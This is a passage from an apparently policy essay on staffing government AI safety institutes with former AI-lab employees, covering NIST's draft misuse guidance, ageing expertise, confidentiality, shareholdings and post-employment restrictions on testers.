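- leave a margin of safety for tricks that attackers discover after release;
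- promise not to sue outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

Its firmest recommendations are about theft. A developer should build a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands only after sufficiently addressing the risk of theft, and should "adjust or halt" development if that risk rises.

The draft also acknowledges that developers have "the most insight" into a model's design, development and basic abilities. But it warns that they may lack the expertise to assess some dangers, because information about subjects such as biological weapons can be closely guarded. Governments guard some of this information, so a state laboratory may be better placed than a frontier developer to write the tests for those dangers, though the developer is better placed to make the model pass them.

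Like AISI, the American institute let companies decide how much risk was acceptable. It told them to weigh risks against their own "organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect their legal duties, and let them meet the objectives however they thought appropriate.

The draft has never been finalized. The institute issued it in January 2025, partly under the Biden executive order that Trump rescinded the same month. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST's list of the centre's work still includes only a second draft. The centre has since put more effort into measurement methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on another draft until the end of March 2026.

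In these documents, public employees, some of them former lab staff, described in detail how to test a safeguard and what evidence to demand. That makes it hard to maintain, as Schmidt did in 2023, that nobody in government could get this right. There is less evidence about whether they could set a threshold strict enough to matter and loose enough to allow useful products, because no legislature has given them that job.

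### Knowledge that ages

A researcher who left a lab in 2023 has never seen how it trains its current models. The field changes fast enough to make her knowledge outdated, and developers could argue that the expertise a government hires will always lag behind their own.

Some of what former lab staff know goes out of date faster than the rest. Facts about a particular model or training run may be useless within a year. Skill at breaking safeguards lasts as long as the person keeps practising, and AISI's red team practises on new models from all the leading companies. Knowledge of how models are trained probably loses the most value, since the institute has limited opportunities to update it.

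The "tour of duty" partly solves this problem. If people stay for two or three years and new recruits replace them, the institute always employs someone who has recently left a lab. Joint research with companies also helps. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved experts from universities and companies whom the regulator can call in quickly when a new model or risk appears.

They also suggest that a team testing a model's internals could include senior representatives of the company that built it, who would have the most current knowledge of the model and could explain an odd result in minutes. But the 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company's employees help decide whether its product is safe. It would be wiser for the representatives to answer the testers' questions and leave before the testers write their conclusions.

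### Secrets that stay behind

People who leave an AI company must usually still keep its secrets. A former OpenAI researcher who joined a regulator could not freely reveal which safety tests the company had abandoned. If she did, the company might sue her, and other developers would hesitate to talk to the regulator.

Her experience is still useful because she knows what to ask. She cannot disclose one company's abandoned tests, but she can advise the regulator to ask every developer for a list of the tests it abandoned. To benefit fully, a regulator needs the power to demand answers, which AISI lacks.

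A government tester who has examined unreleased models from four companies and then leaves to join one of them knows things about the other three that those companies want kept secret. If developers feared this, they might give the regulator less access. A regulator can reduce this risk by showing each tester only what a particular test requires, and by keeping staff bound by its own confidentiality rules after they leave.

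### A shared outlook

Former colleagues tend to think alike, even when nobody has a financial interest. They may agree too readily about which harms matter and what counts as convincing evidence.

AISI's origins give some grounds for this worry. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. It concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Those are serious dangers, but cyberattacks and weapons are also prominent in the companies' own safety frameworks. A regulator with a different background might have started with discrimination, fraud or the effects of chatbots on children.

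However, AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, so a shared outlook has not made its testers lenient. The institute also recruits from the intelligence services and universities. Stein and colleagues would add social scientists, who know how to study a model's effects on its users and on society.

Ties to organizations outside the labs can also matter. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a senior technology adviser to President Biden had used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had links to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people have called this a conflict of interest. Officials may support the same policy as a company because they think it is right, so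 agreement alone is weak evidence of a conflict. Still, a duty to declare funding links would reveal ties that a rule covering only previous employers would miss.

### Shares in the companies

Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. After joining the institute, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the spring of 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A $100,000 stake at the lower valuation would be worth up to $22.5 million at the higher one, ignoring dilution from new shares. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right.

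Selling their shares is the cleanest remedy, because officials with no shares gain nothing from a favourable report, but it makes recruitment harder. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, and the best-qualified candidates are likely to own the most. A researcher who moves to a government institute may have to accept a much lower salary and give up any future growth in the shares she has already earned.

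A government could instead let staff keep their shares and exclude them from decisions about that company. This works well in an agency that oversees thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A tester with Anthropic shares could not work on Anthropic's models, and her harsh report on OpenAI might raise the value of her shares by helping Anthropic compete. A director excluded from decisions about one leading company would miss a large part of the job. The White House would have faced the same difficulty if it had kept Burns but barred him from matters involving Anthropic.

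Removing people because of where they used to work goes much further than managing a conflict of interest. If applied consistently, this policy would exclude Christiano, Leung and Irving, and the institutes would lose much of the expertise they have acquired.

### Moving on to the labs

People on a tour of duty at a safety institute expect to leave, and a lab is the obvious next employer for an AI researcher. Someone who hopes to work at Google DeepMind next year may hesitate to write a damaging report about its models this year. Critics of the FDA have the same worry about drug reviewers.

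The prospect of a job at an AI company may also encourage institute staff to test its models harder. A red-teamer who finds a jailbreak that the company's own staff missed has shown a skill the company wants, so attacking models aggressively is a good way to get a job offer. This applies less to staff who set standards or decide whether a safety case is adequate, since a company has little reason to hire an official who delayed its launch.

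Banning institute staff from joining a developer for, say, a year after they leave would reduce the temptation to favour a future employer, and the secrets they had learned would have time to go out of date. But it would make a poorly paid job even less attractive, unless the government paid people during the gap. It makes sense to apply the longest bans to the few officials who make the final decisions and shorter ones to the testers.

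Published tests are another protection. If AISI reports how it attacked a model and how long the attack took, other testers can repeat the work and spot a suspiciously lenient result. The pause in the American centre's reports also weakens this check, because nobody outside government can compare what its staff concluded about a company with what later attacks revealed.
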